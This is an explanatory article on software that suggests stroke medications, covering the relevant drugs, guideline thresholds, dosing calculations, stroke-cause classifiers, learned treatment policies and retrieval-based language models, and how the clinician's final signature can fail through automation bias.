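# Clinical decision support that suggests medications for stroke patients, and the clinician's final decision

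## Stroke medicines, decision support and the prescriber's role

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that uses a patient's data to advise a clinician on that patient's care. In stroke medicine, some of these systems use the patient's record, and sometimes brain scans, to suggest drugs, such as a clot-dissolving drug or three weeks of aspirin and clopidogrel. A suggestion has no effect until a clinician orders the drug. The prescriber is the clinician who has the legal right to sign the order and does so. This is usually a doctor, but in some countries it can also be a specialist nurse or a pharmacist.

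The software is meant to keep every guideline threshold in view at any hour, and the prescriber is meant to notice when it is wrong about the patient. This arrangement can fail if prescribers ignore good suggestions or stop checking suggestions before signing. Researchers have looked for both failures in tests on past cases, in experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions and, in China, in a trial across 77 hospitals. To understand their results, readers need some idea of which drugs are involved and what a mistake with each of them does.

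### Two kinds of stroke and two scales

In an ischaemic stroke, a blockage, usually a clot, cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain. In a haemorrhagic stroke, a vessel bursts and blood leaks into or around the brain. Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, put the ischaemic kind at more than 80% of strokes in the United States and more than 60% worldwide. Both kinds can cause a drooping face, a weak arm and lost speech, and only a scan can reliably tell them apart. Clinicians need a CT or MRI scan before they give a clot-dissolving drug, because a drug that saves a patient with an ischaemic stroke can kill one with a haemorrhagic stroke. In a haemorrhagic stroke, the urgent drug treatment is mostly to reverse any blood thinner the patient takes and to control blood pressure. Clinicians have more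 drug choices to make in ischaemic stroke and in transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a related event whose symptoms pass quickly but which often comes before a full stroke.

Clinicians measure stroke severity with the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS). The examiner scores consciousness, vision, movement, sensation, language and a few other functions for a total between 0 and 42, with higher scores meaning a more severe stroke. Drug trials usually call a stroke minor at 3 points or fewer, or at 5 or fewer. The score predicts death and independence well, but Prabhakaran and colleagues warn against basing decisions on it alone. A patient who scores only 2 may still be disabled, for example by a leg too weak to walk on.

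The modified Rankin Scale measures disability, most often 90 days after the stroke. It runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). At 1, a person has symptoms but carries on with all usual activities; at 2, they have given up some activities but still look after themselves; at 3, they need some help but walk unaided; at 5, they are bedridden. Trials tend to count 0 or 1 as an excellent result and 0 to 2 as independence. The software typically takes the NIHSS as an input, while researchers use the Rankin score afterwards to assess whether the patient benefited.

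### The drug decisions in order of time

Thrombolysis uses a drug to dissolve the clot, and clinicians have to decide within hours whether to give it. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend either tenecteplase (0.25 mg per kilogram of body weight, at most 25 mg, as a single injection) or alteplase (0.9 mg per kilogram, at most 90 mg, over an hour) for eligible patients with disabling symptoms in the first 4.5 hours. If advanced imaging shows brain tissue that can still be saved, the treatment window can extend to nine hours, occasionally longer.

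The main danger of alteplase is bleeding into the brain. In EXTEND, a trial that randomised 225 patients in a later treatment window, 6.2% of those on alteplase had a symptomatic brain haemorrhage, against 0.9% on placebo. Yet more of the alteplase group reached a Rankin score of 0 or 1 (35.4% against 29.5%). Withholding the drug therefore also carries risk, because the clot stays in place and brain tissue dies by the minute. Norwegian researchers stopped a trial of tenecteplase at 0.4 mg per kilogram early because patients on it fared worse than those on alteplase, so listing 0.4 instead of 0.25 in a dosing table would be a grave error, even though the difference looks small.

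Alteplase does not seem to help patients whose stroke symptoms are not disabling. When researchers compared it with aspirin, 78% of the patients given alteplase and 81% of those given aspirin had a favourable outcome at 90 days. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a ten-point summary of the guideline, lists two antiplatelet drugs as the preferred treatment for patients with non-disabling symptoms.

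Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin and clopidogrel, stop platelets from clumping and suit patients whose clot did not come from the heart. Aspirin alone has a modest benefit. In the International Stroke Trial (19,435 patients), 2.8% of those on aspirin had another ischaemic stroke within 14 days, against 3.9% of those without it, and rates of haemorrhagic stroke hardly differed. After a minor stroke or a high-risk TIA, adding a second drug helps for a limited time. In the POINT trial (4,881 patients), aspirin plus clopidogrel for 90 days cut the rate of strokes and other ischaemic events from 6.5% to 5%, but raised major bleeding from 0.4% to 0.9%. In a later analysis of the same trial, the benefit came in the first 21 days, while the bleeding risk continued unchanged. Patients are therefore at greater risk of another stroke if a needed second drug is left out, and of bleeding if both drugs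 are prescribed without a stop date.

Two treatments that each suit a patient can also be harmful together. When researchers gave intravenous aspirin within 90 minutes of alteplase, 4.3% of patients had a symptomatic brain haemorrhage, compared with 1.6% of those given alteplase alone, and recovery was no better. Many clinicians now wait a day after alteplase before starting aspirin.

Atrial fibrillation (AF) is an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart, and these can travel to the brain. Patients with AF need an anticoagulant, a drug such as apixaban or warfarin that slows the clotting proteins. Giving them aspirin instead leaves them exposed to another stroke. Giving an anticoagulant instead of aspirin to patients whose stroke had no source in the heart adds a risk of bleeding for no benefit. In a trial of 2,206 such patients described by Prabhakaran and colleagues, 17.8%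 of those on warfarin had another ischaemic stroke or died within two years, compared with 16% of those on aspirin. Giving both drugs as a precaution is also unwise. In a pooled analysis of two trials in AF, the rate of major bleeding was 1.5% a year on warfarin alone and 4.95% a year on warfarin with aspirin, and adding aspirin had no preventive benefit.

When to start the anticoagulant is less settled. In the OPTIMAS trial of 3,648 patients, starting within four days was no worse than starting after one to two weeks, and the guideline describes an early start as reasonable in "carefully selected" patients with AF, such as those with milder strokes. For ischaemic stroke in general, the benefits of early anticoagulation don't outweigh its harms. Across 28 trials, it lowered the odds of another early stroke by a quarter but multiplied the odds of a symptomatic brain haemorrhage by about two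 and a half, and it did not change rates of death and dependence.

In November 2026, the FDA approved asundexian for use with antiplatelet drugs after a mild-to-moderate ischaemic stroke or high-risk TIA that did not originate in the heart, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves First Factor XIa Inhibitor for Secondary Stroke Prevention* (2026). In the trial behind the approval, which had 12,327 patients, 6.2% of those on asundexian had an ischaemic stroke, compared with 8.4% of those on placebo. These figures come from McGovern's *A Quick-Reference Guide for Multidisciplinary Stroke Prevention Rounds* (2026), a pharmacists' checklist that *Pharmacy Times* produced in partnership with Bayer, the drug's maker. Major bleeding was similar in the two groups overall, though HealthDay notes an increase with asundexian in patients over 75 and in the first 90 days.

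Asundexian and apixaban both block clotting proteins, but different ones. Asundexian failed in AF. BioSpace's *Bayer wins first-in-class FDA nod for blood thinner* reports that Bayer stopped a trial against apixaban in 2023 because asundexian lacked efficacy. Asundexian is therefore a blood thinner specifically for patients without AF. Software whose rules date from the previous month cannot suggest it, and software that classes it as an anticoagulant and matches anticoagulants to AF would suggest it to the wrong patients.

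The right use of blood pressure drugs after a stroke depends on the patient's other treatments and conditions. If a patient has a reading of 200/100 and clinicians plan thrombolysis, they must first bring the pressure below 185/110, because high pressure raises the risk of bleeding. If the same patient will have neither thrombolysis nor a thrombectomy (removal of the clot through a catheter), and has no other urgent reason for treatment, Prabhakaran and colleagues find no benefit in lowering the pressure during the first two to three days. In trials, lowering the systolic pressure (the upper number) below 140 after a successful thrombectomy left more patients dependent or dead. Pressure that is too low can starve tissue that is barely surviving.

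The guideline defers to other documents for the years after discharge, including the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline on preventing further strokes. Most patients then need a long-term blood pressure target, commonly below 130/80, and many need a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and slows the narrowing of arteries. Leaving either out raises the risk of another stroke. Excessive blood pressure treatment causes fainting and falls. The usual harms of statins are muscle pain and interactions with other drugs. There is also some evidence that statins slightly increase the risk of haemorrhagic stroke, so clinicians hesitate to prescribe them after a brain bleed. The harm from these mistakes develops slowly, and the ward staff who made them often never learn of it.

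### Fixed rules, learned models and language models

The oldest kind of CDSS runs on rules that people write. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for severe infections. The doctor typed in answers to questions about the patient and the laboratory results. The program then worked through several hundred if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion, and proposed drugs and doses. If the doctor asked why, it displayed the rule it was using. MYCIN never entered routine care, partly because busy doctors had to sit down and type in the answers.

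Current systems can take much of that information from the electronic record, but the principle is the same. A rule for the stroke ward might suggest aspirin and clopidogrel for 21 days if the stroke is ischaemic, the NIHSS score is 3 or less, onset was within 24 hours, and the patient has no AF and has had no thrombolysis. Anyone can inspect such a rule and see where it goes wrong, as it will for the patient with the useless leg and a score of 2, who may need thrombolysis instead. The rule also omits distinctions made in the guideline it comes from. Prabhakaran and colleagues grade each recommendation by its strength and the quality of its evidence, and according to the preamble, guidelines "should not replace clinical judgment". A programmer who has to turn "reasonable in carefully selected patients" into a yes or a no must decide a question that the experts left open.

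A second approach is to train a model on the records of thousands of past patients. It learns statistical patterns, such as which combinations of findings went with AF, which patients bled and what doctors prescribed. Developers don't write the rules, and often nobody can extract them from the model afterwards. Such a model may find signals that no guideline mentions. But what it learns depends on the records, so a model trained to imitate prescriptions can learn local habits. In an Italian study of 1,070 patients on two antiplatelet drugs, which Prabhakaran and colleagues cite, only 7.8% met the entry criteria of the trials that justify the treatment, and 63.2% never received the larger first dose of clopidogrel.

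Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text. An LLM can read a doctor's free-text note, which most rules can't process, and write its advice in ordinary sentences with reasons attached. Those reasons are also generated text and can be fluent but wrong, whereas MYCIN explained an answer by printing the rule that produced it. Some products combine the approaches, for instance by using an LLM to extract facts from the notes and fixed rules to choose the drug.

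### From suggestion to dose

Suppose a man of 70 arrives with a minor ischaemic stroke and no sign of AF. At home he takes aspirin, and omeprazole for his stomach. The software suggests aspirin plus clopidogrel for 21 days. The prescriber looks at the patient, the scan and the heart tracing, agrees, enters the drug, dose and duration, and signs the order. The ordering system may then show a warning, because omeprazole interferes with the enzyme that activates clopidogrel. The prescriber switches him to pantoprazole. A pharmacist reviews the order, and a nurse confirms the patient's identity, usually by scanning his wristband and the drug's barcode, and gives him the tablets.

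The pharmacist's review can be a substantial second check. Under McGovern's checklist, the pharmacist confirms that the drug fits the cause of the stroke, that a patient with AF moves to an anticoagulant, that the chart and discharge summary give a stop date for the second antiplatelet drug, and that no old prescription duplicates the new one. The man's home aspirin, continued alongside the hospital's, is such a duplicate.

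In an emergency, there are fewer checks between the prescriber and the patient. Some hospitals put a pharmacist on the acute stroke team, and McGovern (2026), in *Inside the New Consensus Recommendations for Acute Stroke Care*, reports that across 10 studies this brought thrombolysis forward by about 15 minutes. The evidence is mostly low-quality and retrospective, and it covers the speed of treatment, not whether patients recovered better. The choice of drug also affects how much time there is to catch something the prescriber missed. A nurse can stop an hour-long alteplase infusion halfway through if the patient deteriorates, but tenecteplase is injected in five to ten seconds, which leaves very little time for anyone to intervene.

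Software can enter this chain in different ways, which differ in what happens if the prescriber does nothing. If the software only suggests a drug, the patient doesn't get it. A warning usually responds to an order the prescriber has already begun, and the hospital's settings determine whether that order can still go through. A pre-filled order already includes the drug, dose and duration and needs only a signature, so it is easier to accept than to change or reject. An automatic order goes ahead unless somebody stops it, for example under a protocol that a senior doctor approved months earlier. All of these may be called "decision support". The law attaches certain duties to the final decision, and a hospital can say that a clinician makes that decision in the first three cases, even if the clinician does little of the deciding.

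### How the final decision can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to let a computer's output replace one's own checking and judgement. For example, a neurologist who normally reads the electrocardiogram herself might skip it because the software has already attributed the stroke to small vessel disease in the brain.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion. For example, the software misses atrial fibrillation on a patient's ECG and suggests aspirin and clopidogrel, and the neurologist signs the order even though the patient needs an anticoagulant. An omission error is missing a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, a patient took apixaban that morning, no warning appears, and the doctor orders tenecteplase without asking about blood thinners.

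Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which the prescriber rejects or ignores a correct suggestion. For example, a prescriber who has dismissed five useless alerts that morning also dismisses a sixth that correctly suggests apixaban for atrial fibrillation, and the patient goes home on aspirin instead.

Clinicians and researchers call it an override when a prescriber decides not to follow a suggestion or warning from the software. An override can be right or wrong. Overriding the sixth alert was a mistake, but a prescriber would have been right to override the suggestion of aspirin and clopidogrel for the patient with AF, because the signature is there to catch such errors. If a hospital's prescribers accept nine suggestions in ten, the software may be excellent and the doctors attentive, or the software may be mediocre and the doctors may have stopped checking it. To tell which, someone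 has to establish which suggestions were right.

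## How a patient record becomes a drug suggestion

A correct drug suggestion depends on several conclusions that the software reaches first. Most stroke systems follow roughly the same steps. They collect the patient's data, read the brain scan, assign the stroke to a cause, estimate the risk of another stroke, find the guideline rule that fits, check the drug and dose against the patient's other conditions, and display the result. Some products do only some of these steps, while the system in the Chinese trial of 77 hospitals does many of them. Each step usually treats the previous step's output as fact, so a mistake about the cause can lead to a suggestion that looks sensible but is wrong for the patient.

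An invented patient illustrates the steps. She is 72, weighs 60 kg and has high blood pressure. Her blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, is 1.1 mg/dL. Ten hours ago her right hand became clumsy. Her NIHSS score is 2, the clumsiness doesn't disable her, and her scan shows no bleeding. She has therefore had a minor ischaemic stroke and will not have thrombolysis. In what follows, her details stay the same except for whether her record contains a diagnosis of AF.

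### Collecting the data and reading the scan

The software can read her age, weight and creatinine directly, because hospitals store them in separate fields. Her symptoms, her past illnesses and the cardiologist's opinion of her heart tracing are more likely to be in free text, which the software first has to turn into data. *StrokeClassifier* (Lee, Schwamm and colleagues, 2024) describes a program of the same name that does this with hospital discharge summaries to work out what caused each stroke. One of the two hospitals that supplied the training data did not give the patient's sex in a fixed place, so the researchers' code searched the text for "her" or "his". For medical terms, they used MetaMap, which matches words in a text to a standard dictionary of medical concepts.

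Such matching produces errors that no clinician would make. MetaMap repeatedly found infantile neuroaxonal dystrophy, a rare disease of small children, and Pneumocystis pneumonia, a fungal infection, in the summaries of adults whom StrokeClassifier got wrong. Lee and colleagues list the two diseases next to the abbreviations PLAN and PCP, so MetaMap had presumably misread the heading "Plan" and the American abbreviation for a primary care physician. Misreading "AF" (atrial fibrillation) would be much more serious, but these errors probably did little harm, because nearly every summary contains a plan, and a word that common can't help distinguish one cause of stroke from another.

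Many facts are missing from patient records. In the data for StrokeClassifier, on average 73.4% of the entries for numerical features were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Gaps are especially awkward for AF because "No AF" in a database may mean that clinicians monitored the woman's heart for weeks and found nothing, that they took a single normal tracing, or that the diagnosis is in a letter the software didn't process. AF often comes and goes, so a short recording can easily miss it. *Secondary Prevention of Ischemic Stroke*, a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that prolonged monitoring finds intermittent AF in up to 16% of patients whose clot seems to have travelled from an unknown source. Even a good rule will be wrong about some of these patients if it treats a blank field as "no AF".

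Developers usually train separate software to read scans, using examples that specialists have labelled. The software returns, for example, a probability of bleeding or an estimate of how much tissue the stroke has damaged. A few systems give the scan and the notes to a single model. *Large language models for neurology*, a review, describes one that Song and colleagues adapted from a Chinese language model using data from 1,885 people. It distinguished strokes caused by bleeding from those caused by blockage without an error in their sample.

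In the woman's case, the software only needs to establish that there is no blood. Patients who arrive late are harder to assess, because their treatment can depend on how much of the brain is already dead (the "core"). Prabhakaran and colleagues warn that low density on a CT scan and low estimated blood flow predict dead tissue but do not prove it. Five of six recent trials found that thrombectomy helped patients with a large predicted core. Software that converts the prediction into millilitres and then applies a rule as if that much tissue were dead could rule out treatment for people who would benefit.

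### Assigning the stroke to a cause

Clinicians commonly classify ischaemic strokes by cause using the TOAST scheme, named after the Trial of ORG 10172 in Acute Stroke Treatment. Its five categories are large-artery disease, a clot from the heart (cardioembolism), small-vessel disease in the brain, another known cause, and undetermined cause. The category largely determines whether a patient gets antiplatelet drugs or an anticoagulant.

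StrokeClassifier chooses among the first four categories. It was trained to match the cause that at least two vascular neurologists (stroke specialists) agreed on. Four of its nine classifiers each apply a different standard learning method to about 2,000 features, including diagnoses, the location of the damage and heart findings. A fifth uses one of the same methods but calculates probabilities differently. The other four take the maximum, minimum, mean and median of those five classifiers' probabilities. Each of the nine votes for a category, and StrokeClassifier chooses the one with the most votes.

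The nine votes are therefore not independent, since four of the models only summarise the other five. Voting didn't raise accuracy either. StrokeClassifier agreed with the neurologists in 74.4% of cases on average, compared with 74.7% for logistic regression, the simplest of its models, and 75.0% for the mean of the five. Lee and colleagues argue that voting dilutes the bias of any single model and makes the result more reliable in other settings.

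They tested StrokeClassifier on about 400 patients from a third hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and accuracy fell only a little, to 70%. That is about the minimum that 13 clinicians had told the team they would want before adopting such a tool. But 63% of these patients had a clot from the heart, against 42% in the training data, so labeling every case "heart" would have been 63% accurate. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), dropped from 0.63 to 0.47. Only 37% of StrokeClassifier's large-artery classifications at this hospital were correct.

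Errors about whether a stroke came from the heart matter most for drug choice. For every 100 patients in the training hospitals, StrokeClassifier wrongly assigned about 10 to the heart category and missed about 7 who belonged there. (Lee and colleagues label these figures as false positive and false negative rates, but they only add up as shares of all patients.) If a hospital chose drugs by category alone, the 10 would be given an anticoagulant without a good reason, and the 7 would be given antiplatelet drugs that left the source of their clots untreated. The invented patient belongs to the group in which the classifier most accurately separated heart strokes from others, women of 65 and over, at 85.5%. Accuracy was lowest in men of that age, at 81.2%.

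Lee and colleagues also ran StrokeClassifier on 788 patients whose strokes the neurologists had left undetermined. They accepted an answer only if enough of its nine models agreed (seven for a large artery, all nine for the heart). The program assigned a cause to 563 patients, and it attributed 272 of those strokes to the heart. Nobody can score these answers, because the neurologists had not settled on a cause to compare them with. It would be rash to start anticoagulants on this basis, but an answer of "heart" might well be a reason to monitor the patient's heart rhythm for longer.

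The random-forest classifier in *Causative Classification of Ischemic Stroke by the Machine Learning Algorithm Random Forests* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) looks far more accurate at first sight. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees. Each tree is a flow chart of questions, such as whether the patient has AF or how narrow the arteries in the brain are, which the computer builds from a random sample of the patients and of the available facts. Wang and colleagues built one forest each for heart clots, large-artery disease and small-vessel disease, and assigned each patient the cause with the highest probability. They developed the model on 13,590 patients from 63 Chinese hospitals and tested it on 3,070 later patients from the same hospitals. In that test, the heart-clot forest had an area under the curve of 0.981, which means that it gives a randomly chosen patient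 with a heart clot a higher score than a randomly chosen patient with another cause about 98 times in 100.

There are two reasons to expect the model to perform worse on a ward. First, it relies mainly on AF to identify a clot from the heart, but AF is also one of the main grounds on which neurologists choose that category, so the model partly reproduces the category's definition. It also uses AF diagnoses made by the time of discharge, information a doctor doesn't have on the first day. Second, the researchers excluded everyone whose stroke had an undetermined or unusual cause, which removed 4,619 of the first 18,209 patients, about a quarter. A doctor can't tell in advance whether a new patient belongs to the excluded group.

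In Wang and colleagues' full count of 2,718 patients, the model misclassified 450. It confused the two kinds of arterial disease in 334 cases and confused strokes from heart clots with arterial strokes in the other 116. Only these 116 errors would change the class of drug. Confusing large-artery disease with small-vessel disease is less dangerous, but a patient with a severely narrowed neck artery may need surgery. The error can also affect how long treatment lasts. *2021 Guideline for the Secondary Prevention of Ischemic Stroke* (Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2021) lists severe narrowing of an artery inside the skull among the few reasons for two antiplatelet drugs. The panel in NeurologyLive's *AHA Recommendations for Secondary Stroke Prevention* (2026) puts the course at about 90 days for such patients, compared with the usual 21.

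The model also needs good images of the arteries. When Wang and colleagues removed the two vessel-imaging items, the area under the curve for large-artery disease fell from 0.919 to 0.756. A small hospital without such imaging would get the weaker version, and it may have no stroke specialist to correct the software.

Neither program can be better than its reference answers, and specialists also disagree about what causes a stroke. In earlier studies cited by Wang and colleagues, agreement had a kappa of 0.74 among senior neurologists and only 0.36 among juniors.

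### From the cause to a drug and a dose

The woman has no atrial fibrillation on record, so she fits the rule for 21 days of aspirin plus clopidogrel, and the software would suggest that treatment. Guideline Central's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026), a pocket edition of the American guideline, gives it its strongest grade. After the 21 days, the patient continues on one drug.

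Small changes in her data would lead to a different rule. If she had scored 4, or arrived after 30 hours, the same two drugs would be only "reasonable", and only if the doctors presumed that a diseased artery had caused the stroke. If a genetic test had shown that her body can't activate clopidogrel properly, aspirin with ticagrelor "may be reasonable" instead. To pick the right rule, the software needs the hour of onset, the exact score, the treatment so far and often the cause. If any of these is entered wrongly, the software can follow the guideline and still make a suggestion that doesn't suit the patient.

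With AF on record, the rules point to an anticoagulant. Software then usually calculates the CHA2DS2-VASc score, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with AF. A patient gets 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, disease of the blood vessels, an age of 65 to 74, and female sex. An age of 75 or more is worth 2 points, and so is an earlier stroke or TIA. The woman gets 1 for her blood pressure, 1 for her age, 2 for the stroke and 1 for her sex:

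1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5

Current guidelines differ on whether her sex should count toward the score. The 2023 American AF guideline still includes the point for women, and recommends an anticoagulant from a score of 2 for men and 3 for women. The 2024 European guideline drops that point and calls the result CHA2DS2-VA, so she scores 4. According to *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke*, the European guideline recommends an anticoagulant at 2 or more and allows one at 1, for both sexes.

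The European change rests on expert consensus, and the stated reasons for it are partly practical. *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* quotes the guideline as saying that including gender "complicates clinical practice". *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, a review, objects that women with AF still have more strokes than men after allowing for other risks, and that doctors have tended to undertreat them. The best data on the question come from *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme*, a study of 195,719 British patients with AF. Among those who took no anticoagulant, women had higher stroke rates than men only if they scored 2 or more without the point for sex. The two versions of the score predicted strokes about equally well, but neither was very accurate. Depending on the year, they ranked a patient who went on to have a stroke or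 a similar clot above one who didn't in 62% to 71% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The dispute doesn't change the suggestion for a patient who has just had a stroke. A stroke brings a man to at least 2 and a woman to at least 3 on the American score, and anyone to at least 2 on the European one, so every stroke patient with AF reaches the threshold. The suggestion therefore follows as soon as somebody records the AF, although the score on the screen may look like the reason. The score matters more for people with AF who have never had a stroke.

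The software must also suggest stopping the antiplatelet drugs, because taking them with an anticoagulant increases the risk of bleeding. Guideline Central makes an exception only for patients with active coronary disease or a recent stent. If monitoring reveals the woman's AF on her third day, when she is already taking aspirin and clopidogrel, a program that can only suggest new drugs would recommend adding apixaban to both.

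To choose a dose, the software needs to know how well her kidneys work. A standard estimate of creatinine clearance, the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute, is the Cockcroft-Gault formula. It multiplies 140 minus the patient's age by her weight in kilograms, divides by 72 times the creatinine in mg/dL, and takes 85% of the result for a woman. (The 72 in the formula is a constant and has nothing to do with her age.)

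(140 − 72) × 60 ÷ (72 × 1.1) × 0.85 ≈ 44 mL/min

This is well below the level of a healthy young adult, but the American label for apixaban uses other criteria to reduce the dose. The standard dose in AF is 5 mg twice a day, and it drops to 2.5 mg twice a day if at least two of the following apply: age 80 or more, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. The woman meets only the weight criterion, so she should get 5 mg. Half that dose would give her less protection than the trials of the drug support.

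For rivaroxaban, a similar anticoagulant, the label does base the dose on creatinine clearance. The daily dose is 20 mg for patients with a clearance above 50 mL/min and 15 mg for those at or below 50, so the same woman gets a reduced dose of one drug and a full dose of the other. Each drug therefore needs its own dosing rule, because a general one such as "weak kidneys, lower dose" would be wrong for some drugs.

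Units are another source of error. If someone entered her weight in pounds (132) and the software read it as kilograms, it would calculate her clearance as 96. That looks normal, so nobody would have a reason to question it, and the software would suggest too much rivaroxaban. The mistake wouldn't change her apixaban dose now, but it would in eight years. At 80, she would meet two of the three criteria for a lower dose, but the software would count only one if it had the wrong weight.

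After checking for allergies, bleeding and interactions with her other drugs, the software can suggest starting apixaban 5 mg twice a day and stopping aspirin and clopidogrel, with the start date left to the prescriber. Products differ in how much else they display. "Apixaban, because of AF" is short and easy to accept. If the screen also shows that the diagnosis comes from that morning's monitoring report, the prescriber can read the report.

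### Learning from past treatment

So far, every suggestion has come from a guideline, and the learned models have only supplied facts about the patient. Some researchers want models to learn which treatment to suggest from the records of past patients. The simplest way is to predict the outcome under each option. The developer trains one model on patients who received drug A and another on patients who received drug B. Both models then predict the new patient's outcome, and the software suggests the drug with the better predicted outcome. This could be more personal than a guideline, which gives the same advice to everyone who meets its conditions.

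Reinforcement learning extends the idea to a series of decisions, such as how to adjust blood pressure drugs over several days. The developer divides each patient's stay into steps. At each step the patient is in a state (blood pressure, NIHSS score, laboratory values), the doctors take an action (a drug and dose), and at the end there is a reward, for instance a good Rankin score after 90 days. From many such histories the computer estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in state s if the best available actions follow:

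Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum runs over all possible next actions a′. The formula holds on average, because the same action can lead to different next states. The software suggests the action with the highest Q.

A program that learns from hospital records can't try a drug and see what happens, as a game-playing program can try a move. It can learn only from the treatments doctors chose, and those choices depend on the patient's condition. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, those patients may do worse than the rest even if the drug helps them. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. The following table uses invented figures for a drug that doctors prefer for severe strokes, and shows how many patients were dead or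 dependent after 90 days.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild strokes | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Severe strokes | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| All patients | 165 of 500 (33%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The drug helps in both mild and severe strokes, but in the table's bottom row it seems to almost double the rate of bad outcomes. This happens only because four in five of the patients who took it had severe strokes. The table implies that 22.5% of the 1,000 patients would have had a bad outcome if all of them had taken the drug, and 30% if none had.

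A researcher who knows about severity can correct for it by comparing patients whose strokes were similarly severe. Both kinds of learning make this sort of comparison, but only for factors recorded in the data. Lee and colleagues had an NIHSS score for only about half the patients in their two training hospitals and for 9.2% of those in the third. A model trained on records like these would often lack the severity score that explains the table. Other reasons for choosing a drug are never recorded, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looks too frail for an anticoagulant. In that case the bias runs the other way, and the drug looks better than it is because the frailest patients didn't get it. Randomised trials avoid the problem because chance decides who gets which drug.

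Treatments that few doctors chose are also hard to evaluate. Most doctors give anticoagulants to stroke patients with AF, so the records contain few similar patients on aspirin alone, and those few are unusual. An estimate based on a handful of patients can be far too high by chance, and a program that always picks the treatment with the highest estimate will tend to pick overestimated ones.

Researchers also have difficulty judging a learned policy from old records. They look for past patients whose doctors happened to do what the software would have suggested. If doctors and software agree on half of all daily decisions, and a treatment runs for five days, they agree throughout for only about 3% of patients, which leaves about 300 of 10,000 records as evidence. For these reasons, a learned policy seems to need a trial before anyone uses it to prescribe, much as a new drug would.

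### Language models with retrieved guidelines

An LLM produces text piece by piece rather than estimating drug effects from patient records in this way. Each piece depends on probabilities that the model calculates from all the text before it. If a doctor asks about the woman's treatment, an LLM on its own will answer from patterns it learned from medical writing during training. Developers therefore often add retrieval, in which software searches a store of guidelines for relevant passages, gives them to the model with the patient's notes, and instructs it to base its answer on them.

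*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Angiographic Prediction of Coronary Physiology*, a recent cardiology study, describes the search in unusual detail. The researchers joined four guideline documents into one file and split the text into 500-character pieces, each overlapping the next by 100 characters. A second model converted each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar numbers. The software converted the question in the same way and gave the LLM the five pieces with the closest numbers, with no further step to check that these were the right ones.

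Pieces of 500 characters would be too short for parts of the stroke guideline. The recommendation on two antiplatelet drugs for patients who arrive after 24 to 72 hours is about 570 characters long in the pocket edition, so it can't fit in one piece. One piece might contain the two drugs and the 21-day duration without the condition that the patient has had no thrombolysis.

Researchers are also studying retrieval for stroke. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, had four LLMs answer questions about two German guidelines on diseases of the brain's blood vessels. All four could retrieve text from the guidelines, and one was also run without retrieval as a comparison. Searching from a patient's chart is harder, because a question normally names its subject, while somebody has to notice what is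 important in a chart.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM first condenses the case into a structured summary. A second prompt takes the model through four diagnostic steps that neurologists, radiologists and emergency doctors derived from guidelines. The model must then choose one of four answers: thrombolysis, thrombectomy, standard medical therapy, or no ischaemic stroke. It also assigns a TOAST category, which classifies the cause of the stroke. The fixed list raised the accuracy of the treatment choice by about 4 percentage points on average compared with free answers, but a similar restriction lowered accuracy in identifying the cause by about 5.

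The list also leaves out the decision that matters for the invented patient, which is whether she should take apixaban or aspirin with clopidogrel. Both count as "standard medical therapy", so that is the correct answer with or without AF. Only her TOAST category would differ, and a doctor or another program would have to use it to choose the drug.

Other products combine an LLM with fixed calculations. TechTarget's *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* describes a chatbot that can draw on the patient's record and includes 22 clinical calculators. Using calculators for the arithmetic is sensible because one line of ordinary code can compute the Cockcroft-Gault formula and give the same result every time, whereas an LLM working through the formula can make mistakes. The result will still be wrong if the calculator uses the wrong weight.

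An LLM can make mistakes at several points in the woman's case. Suppose a night nurse wrote "irregular on the monitor, ?AF, cardiology to review" in the middle of a long note, and the LLM's summary leaves it out. The software then searches the guidelines for "minor ischaemic stroke" and finds the passage on aspirin and clopidogrel. The model recommends the two drugs and cites the passage correctly. The search can't correct the omission because it relies on the same incomplete summary. Across the models that Yan and colleagues tested, the models left something out in 38.5% of cases when working alone and in 24.5% with the researchers' framework. The best model still left something out in 14.7%. The study excluded cases with incomplete information, so ordinary charts may well be harder.

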